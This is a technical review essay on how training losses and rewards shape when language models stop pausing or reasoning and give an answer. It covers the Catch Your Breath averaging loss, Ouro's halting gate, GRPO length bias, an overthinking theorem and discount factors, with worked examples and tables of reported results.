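The expected accuracy is a weighted average of each step's accuracy, so no mixture of steps can beat the best single step. The loss, however, averages the steps' predictions before taking the logarithm. If one step puts too little probability on one word and another step puts too little on a different word, averaging their predictions can give a lower loss than either step alone.

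In this invented example, "mind" and "keys" are equally likely to follow "lost his". The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at step 1, and 0.3 and 0.7 at step 2.

| When the model answers | Probability of "mind" | Probability of "keys" | Expected accuracy | Loss on averaged predictions | Average of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at step 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
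| Always at step 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| At step 1 40% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

The Catch Your Breath loss is computed on averaged predictions. It is lowest when the model stops early 40% of the time, even though the expected accuracy is one half whatever the model does. With an outcome reward, the expected reward would be the same however often the model stopped early. Neither objective rewards saving a step, but someone who saw only the stopping times might still think the model had learned to save computation.

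Stopping early some of the time can lower the loss even when waiting makes the model more accurate. Suppose that at step 1 the model gives "mind" a probability of 0.7, "keys" 0.2 and a wrong word 0.1. The expected accuracy is 0.45 at step 1 and 0.5 at step 2. The loss is 0.780 if the model always waits, but 0.732 if it answers at step 1 about a third of the time.

There is a simple condition for when this happens. If a model always waits until the last step $M$, answering at step 1 a little of the time lowers the loss whenever

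$$\sum_y f(y)\,\frac{p_1(y)}{p_M(y)} > 1 .$$

In the table's example, the sum is about 1.48. If the last step's predictions matched the true frequencies exactly, the sum could not exceed 1, and stopping early would gain nothing. Averaging helps only because it corrects errors in the last prediction. The explanation that Galashov and colleagues prefer also requires an imperfect network, because a perfect network's good answers would never get worse.

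Averaging might account for the whole gain on Gemma3-4B, where the difference in average cross-entropy between fixed pauses and the new loss is about 0.022. Suppose two steps predict equally well overall, but their probabilities for the correct token typically differ by a factor of a little over 1.5, with each step sometimes giving the higher probability. An even average of the two would then lower the loss by about 0.022. Successive steps of one network may agree more closely than this, in which case averaging would explain only part of the gain.

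Galashov and colleagues also don't specify how they calculated perplexity for models that can answer at several steps, which matters for interpreting the results. The natural method is to apply the training loss to unseen text, which averages the predictions. They write that the new loss and fixed pauses "differ only in the loss function and the token-readout procedure", so the comparison may be between an average of up to four predictions and a single one. Averaging is valid because, if the model decides at random whether to wait, according to its don't-know probabilities, and then draws a token at random, the averaged probability is exactly the chance that it produces a given token. But a lower perplexity measured this way doesn't show that the model stopped at the right moment.

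Averaging would also explain why deadlines made the model slower. In the table's example, the model does best when 40% of its answers come at step 1. If a deadline forces an answer at step 1 a quarter of the time, it already produces most of those early answers, and the model should request a delay with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the deadline falls at step 1 half the time, it alone produces more early answers than is best, and the model should always request a delay.

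The scores on standard tests are some evidence that averaging isn't the whole explanation. On these tests, Galashov and colleagues had the model take the most probable output at every step, including the don't-know output, so each token came from a single step. The model's MMLU score still improved. The gain could come from stopping at the right moment, but it might also come from training, because the new loss trains the answers at every step where the model might stop, whereas training with fixed pauses covers only the answer at the last step.

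Two measurements on the existing models would help separate the explanations. The first gives every token the same stopping probabilities, set to the model's averages over all tokens, which removes the choice but keeps the averaging. The second removes the averaging by calculating perplexity from one chosen step per token. If most of the advantage over fixed pauses disappeared only in the second measurement, the model's apparent restraint would be mostly a by-product of averaging.

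### A don't-know output that competes with words

The design of the output layer may also make the model stop early on easy tokens. A language model gives every token, including the don't-know output, a positive score and divides it by the total to get a probability, so raising a word's score lowers the probability of waiting. If the don't-know output has a score of 10 and the words together have a score of 5, the model waits with probability 0.67. If the next word becomes easy to predict and its score rises to 500, the probability of waiting falls to about 0.02, even though the don't-know score hasn't changed.

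This would produce short waits after "isn" and "according" even if the model had learned nothing about the value of time. Training would do little to correct these short waits, because accuracy on such tokens is nearly the same at every step. The models' initial bias towards waiting was uniform, so it could still leave large differences between easy and hard tokens.

### A model trained on an average of losses

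If averaging predictions encourages early stopping, a loss that doesn't average them should lack this effect. Zhu and colleagues used such a loss to train Ouro, a family of looped language models. A looped model sends its vectors through the same stack of layers several times, so each extra step is another pass through the stack rather than another pause. After each pass, a halting gate gives the probability of stopping there.

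The main part of Ouro's loss is the average of the cross-entropy losses at the different steps, weighted by the chance of stopping at each:

$$\sum_i s_i\,\big(-\log p_i(y)\big).$$

Zhu and colleagues point out that this loss differs from the loss of the averaged predictions. It takes the logarithm before averaging, so one step can't make up for another step's errors. In the last column of the table above, stopping 40% of the time at step 1 raises the loss from 0.780 to 0.835, and the best policy is to always wait. For any set of predictions, this loss is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the best step.

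Zhu and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would make this the last step. Additional trips through the layers usually lower the loss, up to some depth, so training shifts weight towards later steps. Those steps then have more influence on training and improve further, so their weight grows again, until the model always uses the maximum number of trips. The Catch Your Breath loss has a similar feedback loop, described in the previous section, where answers that never count receive no direct training. But with that loss, the benefit of averaging can keep some of the weight on earlier steps.

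Zhu and colleagues argue that training produces this feedback, but they don't report measurements of a collapse alongside the argument. The finished Ouro models can't provide evidence for it either, because the loss in every stage of their pretraining included an extra term that kept the stopping times spread out. Elsewhere, Zhu and colleagues write that models of this kind can also collapse towards too few steps, so the feedback may not always push in the same direction.

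In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with reinforcement learning, using exactly four passes through the layers for every token. Afterwards, the model still used fewer passes when that was beneficial, which we wouldn't expect from this argument. Part of the reason may be that its halting gate had already learned during pretraining to stop, but they write that the mechanism is unclear.

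Ouro and the Catch Your Breath models differ in much more than their losses, including in how they use an extra step and how much text they trained on, so comparing them can't show that averaging caused the early answers. A direct test would be to train the same network once with each loss, keeping delays free and including no term to spread the stopping times, and compare how often each version stopped before the last step.

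## Do models trained to reason at length face the same problem?

Reasoning models delay their answers by writing out their reasoning first, and the standard published training methods give them no direct incentive to write less. Under an undiscounted outcome reward, a correct answer gets the same reward after 200 tokens as after 4,000. As with pauses, this alone doesn't push a model to use every token it is allowed. Its responses may grow or shrink in training, depending on whether longer reasoning improves accuracy. Where it doesn't, minor details of the training algorithm can determine which happens.

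### Rewards that ignore length

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete recipe for training reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, with a plain outcome reward and a discount factor of 1. Hu and colleagues remark that researchers usually consider such settings suboptimal in other kinds of reinforcement learning, but they found that these worked best for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose results they wanted to reproduce, also earned a reward for correct formatting.

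Other recipes use the same kind of reward. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025) uses it for questions about images, and *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) also rewards only correctness. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, call a discount factor of 1 common practice. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, write that every modern recipe they know of uses a reward that ignores length. They must mean the standard recipes, because they also cite several methods that penalise length. These recipes are public, and companies may use different rewards for their newest commercial models.

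Many of these recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains on groups of responses. It gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a question. Three are correct, with lengths of 200, 900 and 4,000 tokens, and one is wrong. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.58, regardless of its length, and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four were correct, every reward would equal the average and every advantage would be zero.

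Fatemi and colleagues observed the second case when they trained a model with GRPO on easy problems. The loss dropped to zero as soon as accuracy reached 100%. The reward provides no training signal on questions the model always gets right, even though those are the ones where it could most safely write less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the same happens when every response is wrong.

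### A theorem about endless reasoning

Zhai and colleagues make the much stronger claim that overthinking is "the unique optimal behaviour" under a reward that ignores length. They present a theorem that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal under such a reward.

In their setup, the model answers a question correctly if at least $K$ of its attempted moves have succeeded. At each step, it can attempt a move that succeeds with probability $p$, write text that contributes nothing, or stop and answer. Successes are never lost, and steps carry no penalty.

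The proof starts from any policy with a finite expected length. It constructs a second policy that copies the first, except that where the first would stop with fewer than $K$ successes, the second keeps trying until it has $K$. The second policy always succeeds eventually, while Zhai and colleagues argue that the first sometimes fails, because $M$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^M$. The second policy therefore does better, so the first can't be optimal.

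This argument has a gap because it treats $M$ as if it were independent of the results. A policy that keeps trying until it has $K$ successes and then stops never ends with $M$ failures. It is always correct and needs only $K/p$ attempts on average, which is six when $K=3$ and $p=1/2$. The second policy in the proof is itself a counterexample, because it adds at most $K/p$ attempts on average to a policy of finite expected length.

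Part of the theorem still holds if the model can't tell whether its attempts have succeeded. It then has to choose the number of attempts in advance. With $K=3$ and $p=1/2$, its chance of a correct answer is 0.656 after six attempts, 0.945 after ten and 0.9998 after twenty. More attempts would always raise it further, so no finite number is best and no policy that ever answers is optimal. The owner of the EverBetter Wine faces the same problem. Real models fall between this case and the one where the model knows whether it has succeeded, since they can check their reasoning but can't be certain that it is right.

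The theorem also has little bearing on idle text. Once the model has $K$ successes, it earns the same reward whether it stops at once or adds a thousand idle steps. This is the flat-accuracy case from the analysis of pauses, where waste neither raises nor lowers the reward.

As with pauses, a limit on tokens makes the best length finite. A model that can't see its progress should keep trying until the limit, while one that can see it gets the same reward whether it stops at $K$ successes or later. The setup assumes that further reasoning can't undo a success. If it could, the model would sometimes have a positive reason to stop.

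### How much of the reasoning is redundant?

Zhai and colleagues also measured how early in its reasoning a model can give the correct answer. They gave four reasoning models 60 school problems from GSM8K and 150 harder ones from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each model wrote three responses per problem, and 1,880 of the 2,520 responses were correct. The researchers divided the reasoning in each correct response into steps of a few sentences, cut it off after each step in turn, and made the model answer immediately. Once one of these early answers was correct, they counted all later steps as redundant.

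| Model | Redundant steps, GSM8K | Redundant steps, MATH-500 | Redundant steps, hardest MATH-500 level | Average steps per response, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.9% | 21.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 46.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 46.1% | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 61.6 |

In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct responses. On a problem about the domain of $\log x^2$, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, although it could answer correctly after the first. Some of the later steps were about which base the logarithm had. On a problem about converting between number bases, the model needed all 45 of its steps.

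These percentages probably overstate the waste. The method looks for the first correct answer, which may be a lucky guess and which only someone who already knows the answer can recognise. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) proposes a more careful method that samples several answers at each cut and finds the earliest point with the highest accuracy. A model that has found the right answer may also have good reason to check it. When Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number, its reasoning became 68% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

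The measurements also depend on which model reads the reasoning. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the forced answers, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%.

Even the lower figures show a lot of text that the answer didn't require, which agrees with the earlier finding that about half of all reasoning tokens came after the answer had reached its final value. The figures don't show that the reward caused this, because Zhai and colleagues didn't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without a length penalty. A reward that neither encourages nor discourages idle text would also leave a model's earlier habits in place.

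### Does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

If reasoning for too long made answers worse, even a plain outcome reward would teach models to stop. The evidence that it does appears strong. Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's responses to MATH-500 by length and found 93% accuracy in the third and fourth tenths but only 44% in the longest tenth. On the same test, Fatemi and colleagues found that a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged about 3,500 tokens in its correct responses and 11,500 in its wrong ones. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), cites many studies in which very long reasoning didn't consistently improve results.

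But hard problems take longer and produce more errors, so long responses would be less accurate even if every extra token helped. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares responses to the same question and finds that the correct ones are still usually shorter. This controls for differences between problems, but an attempt may still run long because it has already gone wrong.

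A better test compares stopping with continuing from the same point. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) asked models for an answer every 512 tokens while letting the original reasoning continue undisturbed. At each point, they compare the probability that the model's current answer is correct with the probability that its final answer will be correct. Stopping improves accuracy exactly when the first probability is higher. With pauses, the same comparison between $t_i$ and $V_{i+1}$ determined whether training pushed the model to wait.

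R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continued its reasoning four times from each of 379 points at which it had a correct answer, chosen without looking at how its original reasoning ended. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Since every answer was correct at the start, continuing could not raise accuracy, and the figure leaves out the wrong answers that more reasoning would have corrected.

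Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy can appear to fall as reasoning gets longer. Suppose four responses are unfinished and three of them have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the unfinished responses falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy among unfinished responses fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. It fell by 16.8 points because some responses finished and rose by 8.5 because others changed their answers while still under way. The pattern was similar in other models, though at lengths up to 16,384 tokens the improvement from changed answers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

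Some models state the right answer during their reasoning but end with a wrong one. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this answer drift in *Know When to Stop*. In two cases from a mathematics competition, a four-billion-parameter model found the solution, moved on to other approaches and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer.

An outcome reward penalises drift, because the final answer is wrong. But GRPO gives the whole response one negative advantage, so training also discourages the reasoning that reached the right answer. Lee and colleagues instead reward the parts that lead to correct answers and penalise the parts that lead away from them. Adding this to a variant of GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5%, but lowered it on one of them from 50.3% to 47.5%.

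Stopping each response at its best point would improve accuracy only slightly. When Zhou and colleagues used the known answers to do this, accuracy rose by 1.8 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.5 points for the one with seven billion. The number of tokens fell by 39% in both. An outcome reward would reflect the gain in accuracy but not the savings in tokens. These experiments cover fairly small models and mathematics problems, so larger models, or models working on other tasks, might lose correct answers more or less often.

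### Why do responses grow when length earns nothing?

One reason is that longer reasoning can produce more correct answers. If a model gets a question right more often when it checks its work, responses that include checking have positive advantages more often, and training makes them more likely. In the *Open-Reasoner-Zero* experiments, response length and reward rose together at all four model sizes. Correct responses containing phrases such as "wait" or "recheck" were also longer than the average response throughout training. We would expect this if the extra reasoning helped, but something else could have lengthened the responses at the same time.

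*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identifies such a cause in GRPO. The algorithm divides each response's contribution to the loss by the response's length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.005 in a response of 200 tokens but only −0.00025 in one of 4,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong response much less than each token of a short one. Among correct responses, the bias favours short ones. The overall effect depends on how often the model is right, so hard training questions tend to lengthen responses and easy ones tend to shorten them.

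Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO, and compared the corrected version, Dr. GRPO, with the original on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under the original, they kept growing when the reward had almost stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong responses much shorter. The early growth therefore doesn't depend on the bias that the division introduces, and better accuracy is the most likely reason for it. Much of the later growth seems to come from the bias.

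Researchers disagree about the size of the bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as not very significant in GRPO, where the effects of correct and wrong responses roughly balance, but more pronounced in GSPO, a related algorithm. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote more than a model trained only on correct ones, which fits Liu and colleagues' explanation.

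The bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm whose formula doesn't include it. One of the five was the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the growth that Hu and colleagues observed may combine a real benefit from longer reasoning with an artifact of the implementation.

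Fatemi and colleagues describe another bias in PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions to estimate how much each token contributed. In this estimate, the final reward's weight on a token is multiplied by a setting called $\lambda$ for every position between that token and the end. At the common value of 0.95, the final reward mostly affects the last few dozen tokens. If we ignore prediction errors, its average effect per token in a response of $T$ tokens is about $20/T$ of what it would be at $\lambda=1$, or 10% for 200 tokens and 0.5% for 4,000. A negative reward therefore penalizes each token less on average in a long response. Although $\lambda$ works like a discount in this calculation, it changes only the estimate, and a correct answer still earns the same reward at any length.

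This can't explain the results of Hu and colleagues, who set $\lambda$ to 1. Fatemi and colleagues also argue that GRPO lengthens wrong responses because it makes the token that ends them less likely. But the same update also makes the earlier tokens less likely, and at each of those the model continued instead of stopping, so the argument doesn't show that responses get longer overall.

Fatemi and colleagues' experiment on unsolvable problems is more convincing. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in extensive sampling. Every response earned −0.5, so the reward favoured no particular length, yet the responses grew longer during training. With GRPO on unsolvable problems, every advantage was zero, so the reward again favoured no length, but the shortest responses became much shorter. They attribute the shortening to an extra loss term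 that penalises departures from the original model.

Responses can also shrink on problems a model can solve. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO reduced the reasoning of a model that answers questions about sound almost to nothing. Response length also depends on the training questions. *NGRPO* (2025) attributes longer responses during training to the removal of groups in which every response was correct, since the remaining questions are harder and need more reasoning.

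## What changes when later answers earn less?

Under a plain outcome reward, response length depends on other influences, such as the difficulty of the training questions or a division in the training algorithm. A discount makes a correct answer worth less the later it comes. This gives the model a reason not to wait when waiting gains nothing, and a strong enough discount also makes very small gains not worth waiting for. The right strength is hard to choose because a discount that hardly matters over three pauses removes almost the whole reward over a thousand reasoning tokens. In several experiments, strong discounts made models less accurate.

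### The ratio rule

In the first version of *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov and colleagues proposed two schedules, one geometric and one linear:

$$\gamma_i = \gamma_0^{\,i-1} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma_i = 1-(i-1)(1-\gamma_0).$$

With $\gamma_0 = 0.9$, a correct answer at the first four steps earns 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 under the geometric schedule and 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under the linear one.

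Under the geometric schedule, taking one more step and then answering is better than answering now if $\gamma_0 t_{i+1} > t_i$, or

$$\frac{t_{i+1}}{t_i} > \frac{1}{\gamma_0}.$$

The chance of a correct answer must therefore grow by more than a factor of $1/\gamma_0$. In the earlier example, the chances at the four steps were 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.86, so they grew by factors of 1.6, 1.063 and 1.012. The table gives the expected reward for answering at each step.

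| $\gamma_0$ | Growth needed | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1.010 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.834 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 1.020 | 0.500 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 0.809 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 1.111 | 0.500 | 0.720 | 0.689 | 0.627 | 2 |

A discount also makes the best number of steps depend on how hard the token is. On the easy token from the same example, the chance of a correct answer rose only from 0.970 to 0.973 over four steps. With free delays, the best policy was still to take all four steps on both tokens, but with $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ it is to take four on the hard token and one on the easy token.

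The linear schedule requires more growth at each step the model waits. With $\gamma_0 = 0.9$, the required growth is 1.111 at the first step, 1.125 at the second and 1.143 at the third, and the reward reaches zero at step 11. The two schedules are nearly identical when the model takes only a few steps and $\gamma_0$ is close to 1.

Galashov and colleagues write that a model should ask for another step only when its discounted accuracy at that step would be at least as high as it is now. Like their rule without a discount, this rule compares only the current step with the next, so it can miss a later improvement that the loss takes into account.

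### A weak discount on three pauses

Galashov and colleagues tested $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ on Gemma1-2B, with up to three pauses after every token and no deadline. The model answered earlier on average than it did without a discount, but its requests for delay matched the gains from waiting only slightly better. Its perplexity was worse, and the researchers described even this weak discount as harmful in the first version of their paper. Stronger discounts reduced performance further in pilot experiments. The researchers concluded that the loss works best with no penalty for time and no forced stops.

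This result is weaker evidence against discounting than it seems. Perplexity ignores time, so we would expect a model trained only to predict well to beat one trained to trade some accuracy for speed. The system also processed all three pauses regardless of when the model answered, so earlier answers saved no computation and the experiment could measure only the accuracy lost to discounting.

The scoring may also explain part of the increase in perplexity. If Galashov and colleagues left the discount in the loss when they scored the model on unseen text, each step of delay would add $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, to the loss and raise perplexity by about 1%, even if the predictions were just as good. That matters because the new loss's whole advantage over fixed pauses on this model was only 2.7%.

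### Breaking ties by length

Reasoning models generate hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, so their discount factor has to be very close to 1. After 200 reasoning tokens, a factor of 0.99 per token leaves 13% of the reward, and a factor of 0.9999 leaves 98%. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens as the factor approaches 1.

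Suppose a response ends at step $\tau$ and earns $\gamma^{\tau-1}$ if it is correct and nothing otherwise. Let $p$ be the model's probability of a correct answer, $L$ the average length of its correct responses, and $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $(1-\varepsilon)^{\tau-1}$ is close to $1-\varepsilon(\tau-1)$, so the expected reward is

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big(1-\varepsilon(L-1)\big).$$

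If the maximum length is $H$, the error in this approximation is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2$.

If two policies are equally accurate, the one with shorter correct responses earns more. If one is more accurate, its advantage in accuracy outweighs any disadvantage in length when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A discount close enough to 1 therefore ranks policies by accuracy first, and by length only when their accuracy is equal.

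Ayoub and colleagues state this result using Blackwell optimality, a concept David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor from some value up to, but not including, 1. They prove that every such policy has the highest achievable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average.

They also prove that such a policy exists whenever the model can choose from only finitely many policies. The difference between two policies' discounted rewards is a polynomial in $\gamma$. Unless the two are always equal, this difference is zero at only finitely many values of $\gamma$, so the ranking of the policies stays the same for all $\gamma$ between some value below 1 and 1 itself. A model that always outputs its most probable token meets the condition, because with a limited vocabulary and a maximum length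 it has only finitely many ways to respond.

Their example with three policies shows both the benefit and the danger of rewarding later answers less. Two of the policies always reach the right answer in either three or four steps, but one takes four steps 20% of the time and the other 60%. The third always stops after two steps and is right 90% of the time. The percentages here are invented.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average length | Reward at $\gamma=1$ | At 0.99 | At 0.90 |
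|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually three steps | 100% | 3.2 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.794 |
| Usually four steps | 100% | 3.6 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.761 |
| Always two steps | 90% | 2.0 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.810 |

Without a discount, the first two policies earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the shorter one. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the shorter one earns more. At $\gamma = 0.90$, the policy that stops after two steps earns the most, even though it gets one answer in ten wrong. It takes the lead when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.915. If it were right 99% of the time, that threshold would be about 0.992, because the threshold moves closer to 1 as the accuracy gap shrinks.

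Ayoub and colleagues conclude that, up to a point, there is no trade-off between accuracy and length. The theorem shows that the model can drop any text that adds nothing to its accuracy. It doesn't show how much of this text there is, and it gives no reason to drop text that adds almost nothing. In the four-step example, the Blackwell optimal policy is to wait for the last hundredth. Discount factors below 0.988 would make the model stop sooner, so they don't count as close enough to 1, even though calibrated waiting may require stopping sooner.

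### Training with a discount

Ayoub and colleagues trained their models with this reward:

$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}},$$

where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. The discount applies only to the reward for correctness and counts only the tokens between the tags that mark the reasoning. The reward for correct formatting stays the same at any length. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

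They used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. In the group from the previous section, three correct responses had 200, 900 and 4,000 tokens, and a fourth response was wrong. If all these tokens are reasoning and $\gamma$ is 0.9999, the correct responses earn rewards of 0.98, 0.91 and 0.67. Discounting changes their advantages from 0.58 each to 0.87, 0.70 and 0.08, while the wrong response's advantage changes only from −1.73 to −1.65.

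A discount also gives training a signal on questions the model always gets right, where a plain outcome reward gives none. If the group held only the three correct responses, their advantages would be 0.94, 0.44 and −1.38, and training would discourage the longest one. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1, even to 0.999999, would hardly change these advantages, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks along with the differences between them. The theorem doesn't cover this effect because it concerns the expected reward, not how an algorithm rescales rewards.

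Kassenaar and colleagues object that multiplying the reward by $\gamma^K$ before the group comparison ties the size of advantages to the absolute length of the responses. They describe two alternatives. GRPO-LEAD compares lengths only within each group and gives extra weight according to difficulty. GRPO-λ applies its decay after the comparison, so a response's length can't turn a positive advantage into a negative one. Their own method keeps $\gamma^K$ but gives each of its three reasoning modes a separate base reward and discount.

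Ayoub and colleagues add two safeguards. The first penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy, which they replace with the current model at regular intervals. Without this penalty, a discounted model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The second keeps the amount of training comparable. Discounted models write less, so where this matters, they adjust how many responses each model produces to even out the total number of tokens.

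To choose $\gamma$, they first tuned the other settings for the undiscounted model. They then tried several discount factors and chose the one that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy on the training questions below the undiscounted model's.

### Shorter responses at similar accuracy

They trained two models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, and two larger ones on part of DeepScaleR, another collection of math problems. They tested the larger models on four other sets.

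| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
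| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

The results on GSM8K and MATH are the most reliable because they average three training runs. Responses became 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. The large accuracy gains on other benchmarks are less reliable. For example, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's rise from 14% to 19.33% amounts to fewer than two more correct answers.

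The way they selected $\gamma$ excluded any discount that lowered accuracy in training. This is a sensible way to build a model, and the test questions remain a fair check on the result. But the table shows only that a search can find a harmless discount, not that discounts near 1 are generally harmless. The results don't list the selected factors, so we can't tell how far from 1 they were. Each factor in the search requires its own training run, and the search has to start from an undiscounted model whose accuracy serves as the target.

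Ayoub and colleagues varied the discount factor $\gamma$ on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B. Lower values consistently shortened the model's responses to GSM8K problems but could reduce accuracy.

All of these models wrote fairly short responses, averaging between about 125 and 1,300 tokens before discounting. Long reasoning models can write many times as much, so a discount factor that suited one of these models would reduce a long reasoning model's reward much more.

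### How close to 1 is close enough?

The guarantee applies only when the discount factor is above a threshold that depends on the problem and on the policies the model can follow. A single discount factor used for several questions has to exceed the highest of their thresholds. If one question has a threshold of 0.915 and another has a threshold of 0.992, a factor of 0.99 is safe for the first but favours a less accurate policy on the second.

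Ayoub and colleagues also prove a general upper bound on the threshold, but it is of little use for choosing $\gamma$. The bound approaches 1 extremely fast as the number of possible states grows, and their model treats every sequence of tokens as a separate state. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{20}$ sequences of just four tokens. In practice, a designer has to find the discount by experiment.

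If the discount factor $\gamma$ is too low, the best policy can be not to reason at all. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time if it answers immediately and 90% of the time after 200 reasoning tokens. Reasoning has the higher expected reward only if $0.9\,\gamma^{200} > 0.3$, which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.9945. At 0.99, the best policy is to answer immediately and be wrong 70% of the time. The penalty for moving away from the reference model slows this change but can't prevent it in the long run, because the reference is regularly replaced by the current model.

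A second problem is that the ratio rule depends on relative rather than absolute gains, so discounting allows the most extra computation where the model is least likely to succeed. With $\gamma = 0.999$ per token, a model should write up to about 1,100 more tokens to raise its chance of a correct answer from 1% to 3%, but only 54 to raise it from 90% to 95%. The second improvement produces more correct answers for far less computation. A fixed penalty per token would not distort the choice in this way.

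Discounting also gives the model no incentive to give up early on a question it can't solve, because a wrong answer gets a reward of zero whether it takes ten tokens or ten thousand. The expansion shows the same thing, since $L$ is the average length of correct responses only. If all the responses in a group are wrong, GRPO still gives each an advantage of zero from correctness.

Wrong answers can still get shorter. Without a discount, only 14% of Phi-4's answers to AIME 2025 were correct, and the discount shortened its average response by 464 tokens. If only the correct responses had become shorter, they would have had to lose about 3,300 tokens each on average, more than twice the length of an average response, so the wrong ones must have become shorter too. This is likely because the model can't tell in advance which responses will be correct, so it learns to write less in all of them.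 That saves computation on questions the model can't solve, but it could also cut short its reasoning on hard questions it might have solved.

### Credit that fades before it reaches the early steps

Researchers knew of some problems with strong discounts before Ayoub and colleagues published their study. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (early 2025), Yeo, Tong and colleagues trained two models with PPO and a plain reward for correct answers. The responses grew until many of them exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. In later experiments, they gave shorter correct answers a higher reward, penalized repetition, and used a separate discount factor for each reward.

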